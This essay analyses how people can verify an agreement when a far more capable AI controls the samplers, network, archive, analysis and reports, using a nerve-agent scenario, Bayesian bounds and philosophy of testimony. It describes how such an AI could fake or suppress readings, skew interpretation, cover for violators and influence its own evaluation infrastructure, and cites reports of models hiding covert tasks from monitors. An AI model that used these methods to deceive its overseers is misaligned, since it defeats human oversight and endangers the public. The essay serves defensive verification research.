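# Verifying compliance when the evidence passes through the party being checked

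## What does it mean for evidence to pass through the party being checked?

Verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Sometimes the evidence reaches the checkers through the party they are checking. In a hypothetical future case, an AI far more capable than people runs most of the chemical industry and has agreed with them not to make nerve agents in its factories. If it broke the agreement, air samplers on the factory vents would pick up traces. But the AI also runs the samplers, the network that carries their readings, the archive that holds them and the laboratories that test the filters. Every week people receive a report that the samplers found nothing, and they have to decide how much to believe it.

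The *Verification* entry in the United Nations library's thesaurus covers measures to determine whether the parties to an international agreement comply with it. The same idea applies to agreements with a company or an AI. An agreement here is an undertaking whose breach would leave some trace. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues set aside promises that concern only beliefs or intentions, because nobody could verify them even in theory. The checked party is the state, company or AI system whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is whoever must judge that compliance. The evidence channel is the whole path from a fact to the verifier's belief. A checked party controls a channel when it can decide what the channel shows, regardless of the facts.

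A small literature already covers agreements between people and AIs. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris imagine a company that suspects its AI of working against it and offers to donate to a foundation that looks after the AI's interests. In return, the AI stops sabotaging safety research, reports the security holes it knows about and does not try to take over the company. Stastny and his co-authors accept that people could not verify some of these promises at the time. Cleo Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* also makes payment depend on verifying that the AI complied, and Nardo lists how to verify this among the open problems.

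### The links of a channel

The nerve-agent channel has five links, and control means something different at each.

The party being checked can first affect the evidence at the instrument, such as a sampler that draws air through a filter. If it controls the sampler, it can fabricate a reading by piping clean air past the inlet, or suppress one by switching the sampler off on the night the reactor runs. Less obviously, it can choose where the sampler hangs and which compounds it can detect, so that every reading is true but none comes from the place that matters.

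During transmission, a party that runs the network can replace a message, drop it and blame a fault, or delay it. A true alarm that arrives three weeks late may be useless because the stock has already moved.

A party that controls the archive can also alter old records, or produce on request only the records that suit it. Researchers at Redwood Research rely heavily on stored records. They expect that people will later have more powerful AI models that they trust, and better tools for reading an AI's motives, and could then establish whether the early AI cheated, "if we keep the appropriate records".

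Analysis turns filters and numbers into a finding. Suppose a filter carries a faint trace of a precursor chemical. The trace could indicate production, or it could be residue from a pesticide plant next door. A party that controls the analysis can get the finding it wants without changing the data, because it sets the threshold for an alarm and explains any result that crosses it. Manipulating the interpretation this way is harder to catch than forgery, since auditors who later checked the data would find nothing wrong with them.

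Last comes the report, where somebody boils a million readings down to a page and selects what goes on it.

The party being checked may be able to falsify the evidence by controlling just one link in the chain that produces and delivers it. For example, it could replace a sampler's accurate output as it crosses the network, or rig the sampler so that even a secure network delivers false data.

A mild version of the problem exists today. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and capability report issued with the model, that its staff had used the model extensively, under time pressure, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure and analyze the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, could influence the infrastructure used to measure it. It judged the risk insignificant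 in this case because models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is weaker, since some of the evidence behind it may have come through that same infrastructure.

In a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, Anthropic specifically claimed that the model was unable to undermine the assessment of its alignment. It based this claim partly on the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and its limited opportunity to collude. Such limits can cease to hold as newer models are developed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, ranks the newer model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling the contents of its own written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks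 without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### What a clean reading is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to put numbers on the damage. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of compliance divided by the probability of violation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the party complies, divided by the probability of seeing it if the party violates. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

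Suppose the verifier is initially 60% confident that the AI is complying, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The sampler reads "compliant" 98% of the time when the AI complies and 5% of the time when it does not. A "compliant" reading therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.05 = 19.6. It raises the odds to 1.5 × 19.6 = 29.4, and the verifier's confidence to about 97%.

Now suppose that a violator can fake a clean reading half the time. In the other half the sampler works normally and misses the violation 5% of the time. A violator therefore shows a clean reading with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. The likelihood ratio drops to 0.98 / 0.525, or about 1.87, and belief reaches only 74%. If a violator can always fake the reading, belief stays near 60%. (It even slips a little below, because an honest party's sampler gives the occasional false alarm and a cheat's never does.)

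In general, let p be the probability that a violator can fake a clean reading, and m the probability that an untouched sensor misses a violation. A violator then shows a clean reading with probability p + (1 − p) × m, which is at least p. A complying party shows one with probability at most 1, so the likelihood ratio of a clean reading in favor of compliance cannot exceed 1/p.

| Chance p that a violator can fake the reading | Ceiling 1/p | Actual likelihood ratio | Belief in compliance after a clean reading |
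|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 19.6 | 97% |
| 1% | 100 | 16.5 | 96% |
| 10% | 10 | 6.8 | 91% |
| 50% | 2 | 1.87 | 74% |
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.08 | 62% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.98 | just under 60% |

The ceiling does not depend on how good the sensor is. At p = 50%, a perfect sampler, which never misses and never gives a false alarm, would raise belief to 75% instead of 74%. Money spent on the sensor is therefore mostly wasted while somebody else may control its output.

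Taking more readings may not help either. It depends on what the 50% stands for. If each fake is a fresh gamble that fails half the time, ten clean readings in a row multiply up to a ratio above 500, and the verifier can be nearly certain. But perhaps the AI either has the sampler in hand or does not, and the verifier simply doesn't know which. In that case a violator produces a thousand clean readings about as easily as one, p for the whole series is still 50%, and belief never passes 75%. (What several different channels are worth together turns on much the same question, whether they can all fail at once.)

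Long channels are also less reliable than they look, because a violator needs to control only one link. If it has an independent one-in-ten chance of controlling each of the five links, it has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of controlling at least one. That alone limits the likelihood ratio to about 2.4.

Alarms keep much more of their value as evidence than clean readings do. At p = 50%, an alarm lowers belief in compliance from 60% to about 6%, compared with 3% for a sampler nobody can tamper with. A channel that the checked party partly controls can therefore still expose a violation, even though a clean reading from it is weak evidence of compliance.

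The awkward part is p, which is the verifier's own estimate. Strictly, it should cover willingness as well as ability, since a violator might be able to fake a reading but not dare to. Harack and colleagues borrow from cryptography the covert adversary, who follows the checking procedure only to the extent that cheating might be detected. For such an adversary, willingness and ability are nearly the same, because it will fake any reading it can fake unnoticed. The calculation also takes the sampler as given, but a party that can choose which tests exist has a further advantage and may not need to fake anything.

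### Three degrees of dependence

How much trouble the verifier is in depends on how much else it has.

In the mildest case, the checked party supplies only some of the evidence. For example, an AI might run the samplers while people have their own satellites, or a few chemists who can collect samples at the fence with their own filters. A faked reading then has to agree with sources the AI doesn't control. Most verification between states works like this. Harack and colleagues count satellite imagery and intelligence operations as unilateral techniques, which need no cooperation from the state being checked. They value these techniques chiefly as a check on false or incomplete declarations, and say they reveal little about what a rival's data centers are computing.

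A verifier is worse off when the checked party supplies all the evidence. The 1/p ceiling then applies to all the evidence together, where p is the chance that a violator could have produced all of it. The verifier still has its starting belief and its own estimate of p, and can reason correctly from them to a modest conclusion, such as 74% confidence.

Even that is lost when the checked party also shapes how the verifier reasons. If the AI's laboratories established that the sampler misses 5% of violations, and that nerve-agent production gives off these traces and no others, then the numbers that go into Bayes' rule come from the checked party too. The value of p might as well. Suppose the true value is 50%, but the AI's security analysis persuades people that it is 1%. They will do the calculation correctly and get 96% instead of 74%, and they won't be able to detect the error from the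 calculation itself. Anthropic's account of the Opus 4.6 evaluations describes a small, early version of this concern, that teams may "accept code changes they don't fully understand".

The clearest existing example of the two worse conditions is the position of AIs themselves. In the discussion under *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, one reader objected that an AI can hardly verify that a company really signed a contract for its benefit and isn't faking the AI's surroundings. A reply distinguished tight from loose deployment. In a tight deployment, the company filters and edits what the AI reads, and even its chain of thought and internal activations, so the AI has little reason to trust the company's promises. In a loose deployment, the AI moves freely around the internet and is harder to fool, just as a video call is harder to forge than an email. But it is also harder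 for people to monitor, so a change that lowers p for one side may well raise it for the other.

### When the counterparty is an AI

In most published designs for verifying agreements about AI, states check other states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how countries could check claims about each other's AI development, and proposes access, such as physical inspections of data centers, where the technology is not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the premise that rival powers may not restrain themselves unless they can trust the others to do the same. Harack and colleagues define the "Prover" as a state and the "Verifier" as another state or an international institution.

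These designs account for cheating. Harack and colleagues want both sides to inspect all the hardware involved and then monitor it continuously. They also want the parties to build and guard a neutral data center together, where software can test one side's data against the rules without showing the data to the other. They note that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished cutting-edge chip, at least not without destroying it, so they see better prospects in separate, simpler verification devices that the parties could make together on older production lines. In the table's terms, all these measures aim to lower p, and they work because each side can examine the tools.

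Examining a device is less informative when the party being checked is an AI. Two rival states have engineers of roughly equal skill, so a device that one side's experts have taken apart and found clean probably is clean. Harack and colleagues hope that mutual verification "among a set of competent actors" might settle the question of who watches the watchers. But if the AI understands chips and software far better than any human inspector, people can examine the device and still not know what it does. They may also have fewer independent sources to fall back on. A human inspector on a site visit is an independent source only if her instruments and the database she compares her results with don't run through the AI. A state that suspects its rival can turn to its own analysts, but people who suspect the AI may find that their analysts are copies of it.

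In a few proposals, the bound party is an AI agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes using smart contracts, programs that release payment once a task meets its terms.

An ordinary smart contract cannot assess a complex piece of work, so *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes adding an "AI judge" that would receive the output and the contract's constraints and return a pass or fail verdict. An AI would then do both the analysis and the reporting. If the judge is closely related to the agent it judges, p has to include the chance that the two err or cheat together.

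*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) aims instead to prevent breaches whether or not the agent is willing to comply. The agent can use automated proof tools, including AI theorem provers. A sound checker accepts a valid proof and rejects an invalid one no matter who wrote it, so the party being checked can supply all of the proof without gaining an advantage, as long as people can trust the checker. The difficulty is in deciding what must be proved. Whoever writes the safety policy must foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. For a self-driving car, it is far easier to say that a crash is unsafe than to list all the situations in which accelerating leads to one. A proof also depends on premises about the state of the world. In the nerve-agent case, one of those premises would be what is in the air at the vents, and people would still need a sampler to establish that.

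## When is it reasonable to rely on a source one cannot check?

Readers of the weekly sampler report cannot repeat its measurements. That alone is no reason to reject it, because nearly everyone gets most of their beliefs from sources they have not checked. A patient believes a cardiologist without being able to read the heart trace, and a chemist uses constants she has never measured. Philosophers call this testimony, a term they use for any case in which one person tells another something, in or out of court.

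### Deferring to experts

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that a layman can rationally believe a claim on an expert's word, provided he has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for it. This holds even if the layman has not done the research and perhaps never could, and even if he cannot judge the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. If such beliefs were irrational, Hardwig argues, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

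Hardwig also thinks that deferring is often more rational than thinking for oneself. Someone who judged everything personally would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. A layman may raise objections, but he has to let the expert settle them, because only the expert can tell whether they are any good. If he asks other experts about the first one, he has to defer to them too. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics article with 99 authors, whose teams measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 that mattered. Many of them would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article.

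Hardwig allows an exception that he says is often important. A layman can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such charges matter less among equals, who can test each other's arguments and will detect a colleague's bias. People checking a much more capable AI are not its equals, and the AI has an obvious interest in what they conclude about its factories. Hardwig's argument therefore gives them a reason to accept what it says about chemistry when it has nothing to gain, but much less reason to accept its account of its own conduct.

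### Is evidence of evidence evidence?

Hardwig also claimed that a layman's reasons for trusting an expert show only that the expert knows what he is talking about, and are not evidence for what the expert says. The expert's case gets no stronger when a layman hears of it, and a chain of authority has to end with someone who has the actual evidence.

Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replies that if we have good reason to think an expert has good reason to believe a claim, we have evidence for that claim. He also argues that Hardwig's position conflicts with Hardwig's own picture of science. If testimony is never evidence, a physicist who relies on a colleague's word has no evidence for what the colleague says, and a layman who hears that physicist has little reason to suppose that she has any.

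Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, makes the case with probabilities. Let P be the claim, E the fact that an expert has asserted it, and K the proposition that the expert has evidence strong enough to support believing it. Using a theorem that Roche proved by generalizing an earlier result of Shogenji's, Moretti shows that E raises the probability of P if three things hold:

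1. The assertion makes it more likely that the expert has evidence: Pr(K | E) > Pr(K).
2. The expert's having evidence makes the claim more likely: Pr(P | K) > Pr(P).
3. Once the hearer knows whether the expert has evidence, the assertion does not count against the claim: Pr(P | E and K) ≥ Pr(P | K), and Pr(P | E and not-K) ≥ Pr(P | not-K).

The first two conditions are not enough, because support of this kind does not always pass along a chain. Moretti argues that the third normally holds for claims in natural science and mathematics. He excludes claims like a forecast of falling share prices, which may come true because a famous economist made it. He also gives a case where the third condition fails. An expert speaks up only when colleagues have found some evidence against her view, so her speaking is a mildly bad sign for that view.

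A source with something to hide can also fail to meet the same condition. Suppose the AI answers for 100 factories that contractors run. It has good evidence of compliance at 80 of them and vouches for all 80, of which 76 do comply. Of the other 20, ten comply and ten do not. The AI vouches for nine of the ten violators, to cover for them, but for only one of the ten that comply, and admits it is unsure about the rest. Of the 90 factories it vouches for, 77 comply, or 85.6%, which is slightly below the 86% compliance rate for all 100.

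When the AI vouches for a factory, the probability that the AI has good evidence about that factory rises from 80% to 89%. Good evidence favors compliance, but the factory is slightly less likely to be compliant than before the AI vouched for it.

When the AI reports on its own conduct, the first condition may also fail. If the AI would give the same assurance whether or not there was evidence of compliance, the assurance is no reason to think that evidence exists.

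### Trust by default

Philosophers disagree about how much reason a hearer needs to believe a speaker. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, think trust in testimony must rest on other sources of knowledge, such as perception and memory. On their view, people trust reports because they have seen reports match the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and that those reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony.

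Global reductionists require reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. Such reasons are hard to get without circularity, because someone who checks Alice's word by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, is still relying on testimony. Local reductionists require only reasons to trust this speaker on this subject and occasion. If a friend says he has a new puppy, a listener can go and look, and after a few such checks has a reason to believe him about pets. Critics answer that even this is too strict. A traveler who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, and small children learn from parents they have never checked.

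Anti-reductionists start from cases like these. Thomas Reid observed that trust is strongest in childhood, before experience could have justified it, and concluded that it is a gift of nature. C. A. J. Coady argued that nobody has the time or means to check enough facts firsthand to show that testimony is reliable. Tyler Burge holds that people may accept a claim they understand when others present it as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to.

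Contrary evidence can defeat this default entitlement. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) gives the example of someone resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while a voice nearby describes the passing traffic. He is entitled to believe the voice until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

Local reductionists hold that when an AI has a stake in being believed, the verifier needs reasons from a source other than the AI to think it is honest about this subject, even when lying would benefit it. A long record of accuracy about chemistry does not provide those reasons. If all the evidence comes through the AI, the verifier has no such reasons and, on this view, should not believe the report.

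The default view is harder to apply. A motive to deceive is not in itself a sign that a statement is false, since honest parties to an agreement also want people to believe them. The default can still reasonably apply despite a known motive if a lie would probably come to light. It no longer applies when the party also has the means to lie undetected, because the verifier would then expect the same report from a cheat as from an honest party.

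Some defenders of the default, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, require hearers to stay alert for defeaters, such as signs that a speaker is unreliable. This helps only if the signs can reach the hearer. The listener in the parked car can open his eyes, but when the AI runs the samplers, the network and the archive, most signs of a lie would have to pass through the AI, so their absence is weak reassurance.

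Reid argued that we should trust testimony by default because nature disposes human beings to tell the truth. This reason doesn't obviously extend to machines. Developers may train an AI to be honest, but people also need to verify that the training worked.

Trusting instruments instead of speakers does not rule out deception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* reports Paul Faulkner's argument that testimony calls for stricter standards than perception, because people can lie and objects cannot. Christopher Green replies that people also make fake objects, which deceive anyone who looks at them. A rigged sampler is such an object, so reading its dial is no safer than reading the AI's report.

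### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman thought that reliance on experts need not be as blind as Hardwig had made it seem. He asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and found five kinds of evidence that might help. Verification is harder than the case he considered, because the verifier may have no rival expert to consult and needs to know whether the source is honest as well as knowledgeable.

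Novices who listen to experts argue usually cannot judge the technical premises, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other has no reply. Goldman takes this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He warns that smoothness and speed are poor guides, since a coached witness has both. If an AI out-argues every human inspector, that only confirms that it knows more than they do, since it would presumably win whichever side it took.

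Novices can also ask how many other experts agree. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if she is just as likely to follow the first when he is wrong as when he is right, like the disciple of a guru. Ten more copies of the AI might be ten disciples. (How much partly independent sources add is a larger question.)

Goldman treats ratings and credentials as another form of agreement, since the people who award a degree are satisfied that the student has learned what they themselves believe. A human chemist's diploma is some evidence that she can read a filter, but it is weaker evidence if the AI taught the courses and marked the exams.

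A novice can often discover an expert's interests and biases more easily than anything else about the expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lied, since companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs. Evidence about interests is available even when the AI controls all the other evidence, because people know from the agreement itself what the AI would gain by hiding a breach. But this evidence only gives them reason to trust the AI less, except when the AI reports something against its own interest, such as an accident at one of its plants.

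Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, only people with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. So people who know no astronomy can still find out that astronomers are good at predicting eclipses, just as they can see whether a mechanic's repair worked.

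An AI could build up an excellent record of making medicines that cure people and bridges that stay up, which would establish its competence. A record of honesty about compliance is much harder to build, because time alone does not reveal to everyone whether a factory made nerve agent last March. If the only record is a file of the AI's past assurances, marked as correct in the AI's own archive, it gives no further reason to believe the AI.

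### Bootstrapping

The trouble with that file is a fault in reasoning that philosophers call bootstrapping, which Jonathan Vogel and Stewart Cohen have both analyzed. Vogel's example is a driver who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. She sees that the gauge reads full and concludes that the tank is full. Because the reading matches that conclusion, she also concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this every day for a month, she decides that the gauge is reliable.

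She has learned nothing about the gauge, even though each step looks harmless. A broken gauge agrees with itself as often as a working one does, so each "success" has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do thirty of them combined.

Cohen raised this objection against any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they have reason to think it reliable. Belief by default seems open to the objection, because a verifier who may accept each of the AI's reports as true can count them up and conclude that the AI has never been wrong. Reductionists avoid this by requiring independent reasons to trust the AI before accepting its reports. Defenders of belief by default need an extra rule, and a natural one is that anyone assessing a source must set aside what the source itself has supplied. The rule is sensible, but in the nerve-agent case it may leave the verifier with no evidence for assessing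 the AI.

Comparing different outputs of the same source is a little better than bootstrapping. The verifier could check whether the electricity a plant reports using fits the quantity of pesticide it reports making. A careless liar might report figures that don't fit, so a match is some evidence of honesty. That evidence is weaker the less likely a liar is to make this mistake, and a capable AI that keeps both records would rarely make it.

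Bootstrapping is also easy to miss when enough people or steps separate the source from the check. If human chemists match a filter's residue to a harmless compound using a reference library that the AI compiled, they are checking the AI's claim partly against the AI's own work.

### Testimony or instrument reading?

Some philosophers deny that a machine can testify. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, draw on Robert Brandom's view that asserting a claim is an action by which the speaker takes responsibility for defending it. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who says the house is on fire but cannot really mean it, because he doesn't understand that he should now flee. Sparrow and Flenady argue that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does. They conclude that machines do not testify, and that a machine's outputs can justify a belief only if at least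 one person accepts responsibility for them. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes a related point, that a person who asserts something in public should stake some reputation on it.

Sparrow and Flenady's requirement that a source accept responsibility seems too strong as a claim about evidence. A smoke detector accepts no responsibility, but its alarm is still evidence of a fire. They could answer that the detector's manufacturers and testers take responsibility for it. That answer suggests having a person sign the AI's compliance report. A signature would help if the signer faced a penalty for being wrong and had some way of finding out the truth. If she knows only what is in the report, her signature adds no new evidence, although it gives people someone to blame.

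Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects both testimony and instrument readings as models and proposes a different category, "technology-based beliefs". John Greco, in a talk abstract for UC Irvine's *Knowledge Technology and Society* (2026), sets out four models, in which the AI is an external instrument, an artificial agent, an extension of the user or part of a group. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* uses the language of testimony only as a model for reasoning about AIs, without claiming that they really testify.

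Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, set aside whether an AI can hold justified beliefs. They want trust to depend on properties people can verify, including competence and falsifiability. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) also avoids attributing beliefs or intentions to the AI, though it takes its standards from work on human testimony. Under these standards, a system should be competent and responsive to the needs of the people who rely on it.

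Whether a verifier treats a source as an instrument or a speaker matters mostly because each category suggests different tests. People calibrate an instrument by giving it samples whose contents they know and counting its errors, then assume it will do about as well in use. With a speaker, they also ask about motives and what the speaker would lose by lying. An AI with a stake in the answer calls for both kinds of test.

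It also helps to ask what caused the statement. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) found that language models' standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the large body of text they first learn from, but common in the small set of example dialogues used to train them later. She judges whether such statements are evidence by two conditions from the philosophy of testimony. Roughly, the words have to be about the state in question (reference), and that state has to help cause them (causation). A compliance report can also fail the causation condition. An AI trained to give reassuring answers about its factories may give the same answer after a violation.

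Calibration can miss dishonest reporting when the instrument is also the party being checked. Suppose people release traces of a test chemical near the vents without warning, and the AI reports every release. This shows that the samplers work and that the AI passed on what it found on those occasions. But the AI knows when its own reactors are running, so it could report every planted trace, leave out only those from its reactors, and still get a perfect score. To test its honesty, people would have to plant traces that the AI could not tell apart from its own.

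## Can a deceiver who controls all the evidence be ruled out?

A test with planted traces works only if people can still release something at the vents without the AI knowing. In the worst case they cannot, because everything they see, read or measure comes from the AI. Philosophers have argued for centuries about someone deceived this completely.

### The demon and the vat

In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes set out to discard every belief he could find a reason to doubt. He imagined a supremely powerful and cunning demon that deceives him about everything, so that the sky, the earth and his own hands are illusions. In the modern version, a scientist keeps a brain alive in a vat and wires it to a computer that sends it the signals an ordinary life would produce. The brain believes it is out walking in the sun. *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, in the Internet Encyclopedia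 of Philosophy, mentions the 1999 film *The Matrix*, in which malignant, human-built AIs keep the human race in vats.

Skepticism in this sense does not mean stubbornly refusing to believe things. Echeverri (2025), in *Skepticism*, describes it as the conclusion of a paradoxical argument: the premises look true and the steps look valid, but hardly anyone can accept where they lead. The best-known version goes like this:

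1. If I am justified in believing that I have hands, I am justified in believing that I am not a handless victim of a demon.
2. I am not justified in believing that I am not such a victim.
3. So I am not justified in believing that I have hands.

The first premise relies on the closure principle, which says that anyone justified in believing one thing is also justified in believing whatever obviously follows from it. Another version, the underdetermination argument, compares hypotheses directly:

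1. If my evidence supports one hypothesis no better than its rival, it does not justify believing the one and rejecting the other.
2. My experiences support an ordinary world no better than a demon, because I would have the same experiences either way.
3. So my experiences do not justify believing in an ordinary world.

Fred Dretske attacked closure in 1970 with an example about a zoo. A father sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras" and tells his son that they are zebras. If they are, they are not mules that the zoo has painted. But the father has no evidence against painted mules, since the stripes and the sign would look the same. Dretske thought the father could know that the animals are zebras without knowing that they are not painted mules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* replies that closure does not require the same evidence for both beliefs. It adds that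 if the father had a good reason to suspect painted mules, he would have to rule them out before he could justifiably believe that the animals are zebras. An auditor would have such a reason if the city paid the zoo a bonus for every zebra.

### The argument applied to an agreement

The closure argument carries over to the nerve-agent case almost word for word:

1. If people are justified in believing that the AI complies, they are justified in believing that it is not making nerve agent and hiding the fact.
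2. Every reading, record and report comes from the AI, so none of this evidence justifies believing that.
3. So none of it justifies believing that the AI complies.

The underdetermination argument is that people would see the same clean reports whether the AI complied or hid a violation, so the reports do not change the odds of a hidden violation and cannot rule one out.

This matters much more to a verifier than to a philosopher. A philosopher who gives the demon one chance in a billion can accept that a lifetime of experience will not change that estimate. A verifier who is 60% confident of compliance collects evidence to become more certain, so staying at 60% defeats the purpose. The replies to the skeptic could help only if they gave people a reason for confidence other than the evidence.

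### Do the replies to the skeptic help?

G. E. Moore held up his hands and said that here was one hand and here was another. He was surer of this than of any premise a skeptic could offer, so he concluded that the skeptic had gone wrong somewhere. A verifier has no such certainty to start from, because "the factories are clean, so the AI isn't faking the reports" assumes what the verifier is trying to find out. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, considers a similar appeal to certainty by people who learn that they live in a computer simulation. He points out that people can have good reason to give up even very firm beliefs, such as the belief that nobody has ever walked on the Moon. He says that insisting on a certainty after a reason for doubt has turned up begs the question.

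Robert Nozick tried to say what knowledge requires. On his account, a person knows a claim only if:

1. she believes it;
2. it is true;
3. if it were true, she would believe it;
4. if it were false, she would not believe it.

Philosophers call the last condition sensitivity. To apply it, we imagine the situation most like the real one in which the claim is false, keeping the person's method of forming the belief the same. If there were no chair in front of me, it would most likely be because someone had moved it, and I would see bare floor. So I can know that there is a chair, even though I cannot know that there is no demon, because a demon would fool me about that too. Nozick therefore accepts that closure fails.

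The verifier's question is then whether people would still believe the AI was complying if it were violating the agreement. They would, because an AI that can hide a violation has little reason to commit one openly. On Nozick's account, people can therefore know about chairs but not about factories. His question is still useful to ask about any proposed safeguard. Asking it quickly reveals that another sampler on the AI's own network would add nothing.

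Sensitivity may be too strict, though. Jonathan Vogel gives the example of someone who leaves a glass of ice-cold lemonade in the hot sun, takes a half-hour phone call indoors and concludes that the lemonade is no longer ice-cold. She seems to know this, although she would believe the same thing if some freak event had kept it cold. People who watched a factory burn to the ground can likewise know from what they saw, without any sampler, that it makes no nerve agent today.

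Ernest Sosa proposes replacing sensitivity with safety. A belief is safe if someone could not easily have held it on the same basis and been wrong. Demons are far-fetched, so the belief that there are none is safe. Whether a belief in compliance is safe depends on how easily the AI might have cheated, which is what people are trying to find out.

Reliabilists, such as Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot show that the process is reliable. Timothy Williamson reaches a similar result by counting whatever a person knows as evidence, so that a person with real hands has more evidence than a brain in a vat with the same experiences. On either view, people can know that the AI complies, provided that it reports honestly. If it doesn't, they lack that knowledge but feel just as sure. Reliabilism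 at least directs attention to how a report was produced, which people can sometimes investigate.

Contextualists say that the standard for calling a belief justified varies with the conversation, just as the standard for "tall" differs between fifth-graders and professional basketball players. On their view, nearly everyone at home counts as justified in believing that she has hands, but hardly anyone in a philosophy seminar does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not answer a skeptic who says we have no justification at all. Contextualism does not help the verifier either, because relaxing the standard produces no new evidence.

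A related view ties the standard to what the believer has at stake. A faint memory of seeing orange juice in the fridge may be good enough for someone who is thirsty, but not for a diabetic who urgently needs sugar. The stakes in arms control call for a higher standard. Suppose that trusting a violator would be 19 times as bad as wrongly accusing an honest party. Trust is then the better choice only if the verifier's confidence in compliance exceeds 19/20, or 95%, which is far above the level of a verifier who cannot get past 60%.

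Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that "I am a brain in a vat" cannot be true when someone who has always been one says it. He reasoned that words refer to the things that cause us to use them. Such a brain has never come across a real vat, so its word "vat" refers at most to something in the simulation, which is not what holds the brain. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) replies that the skeptic can use more general terms and say only that a computer simulation supplies everything the mind perceives. Even if Putnam is right, his argument doesn't help the verifier, because people learned the words "factory" and "nerve agent" from real factories and real chemicals. The sentence "the AI is secretly making nerve agent" therefore means what it appears to mean and could be true.

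Chalmers replies to the skeptic that people who have always lived in a simulation are mostly right about their world. Their tables exist, though they are ultimately made of computation. But he allows exceptions. Someone who was connected to a simulation only yesterday and now thinks he is in Las Vegas is wrong, because his idea of Las Vegas comes from the real city. The hero of *The Truman Show*, who unknowingly lives on a set among actors, is right about the chair in front of him but badly wrong about the world beyond. Chalmers thinks Truman is worse off than someone in a lifelong simulation. A verifier who reads faked factory reports is in Truman's position. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) says he has no clear picture of how simulators could deceive people about everything, but can easily see how they could use ordinary misinformation to deceive them about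 particular facts.

The most useful reply for a verifier is inference to the best explanation. Vogel argues that an ordinary world explains our experiences better than a demon does. A ball looks round from every side because it is round, whereas a demon would have to contrive each view. *Skepticism and Spatial Objects* (Hasan 2018) defends this approach on the principle that, roughly, a better explanation of all the evidence is more probable. This gives the philosopher reason to think the demon is improbable from the start.

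Honesty has a much smaller advantage as an explanation when the evidence comes from a factory, because one false file can fake a week of sampler readings, whereas faking a whole world would take a vast apparatus. A hidden violation therefore explains the clean reports nearly as well as compliance does. It may explain the evidence better if a chemical has gone missing from a warehouse, or if a plant uses more electricity at night than its declared products require. People who can see such discrepancies can weigh the two explanations, but an AI that controls all the evidence can hide the discrepancies from them.

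### A deceiver with a motive

In *How to Take Skepticism Seriously*, Leite (2009) doubts that our ordinary standards of evidence lead to skepticism about the external world. In everyday life, people usually want a positive reason to suspect a trick before they worry about one. Nobody has such a reason in the case of the demon, but someone checking compliance with an agreement usually does, since people seldom prohibit something that nobody would gain by doing.

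Philosophers disagree widely about how likely it is that we live in a simulation. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, does not take the possibility seriously. Schwitzgebel puts it at about 0.1% to 1%, and quotes Chalmers's figure of at least 25% or so. Schneider, in *Illusory world skepticism*, argues that if we live in a simulation, a superintelligent AI may have built it to deceive us. She calls this a "serious epistemic threat", meaning that it is likely, or at least not remote enough to dismiss as fiction, though she allows that its probability may be below 10%.

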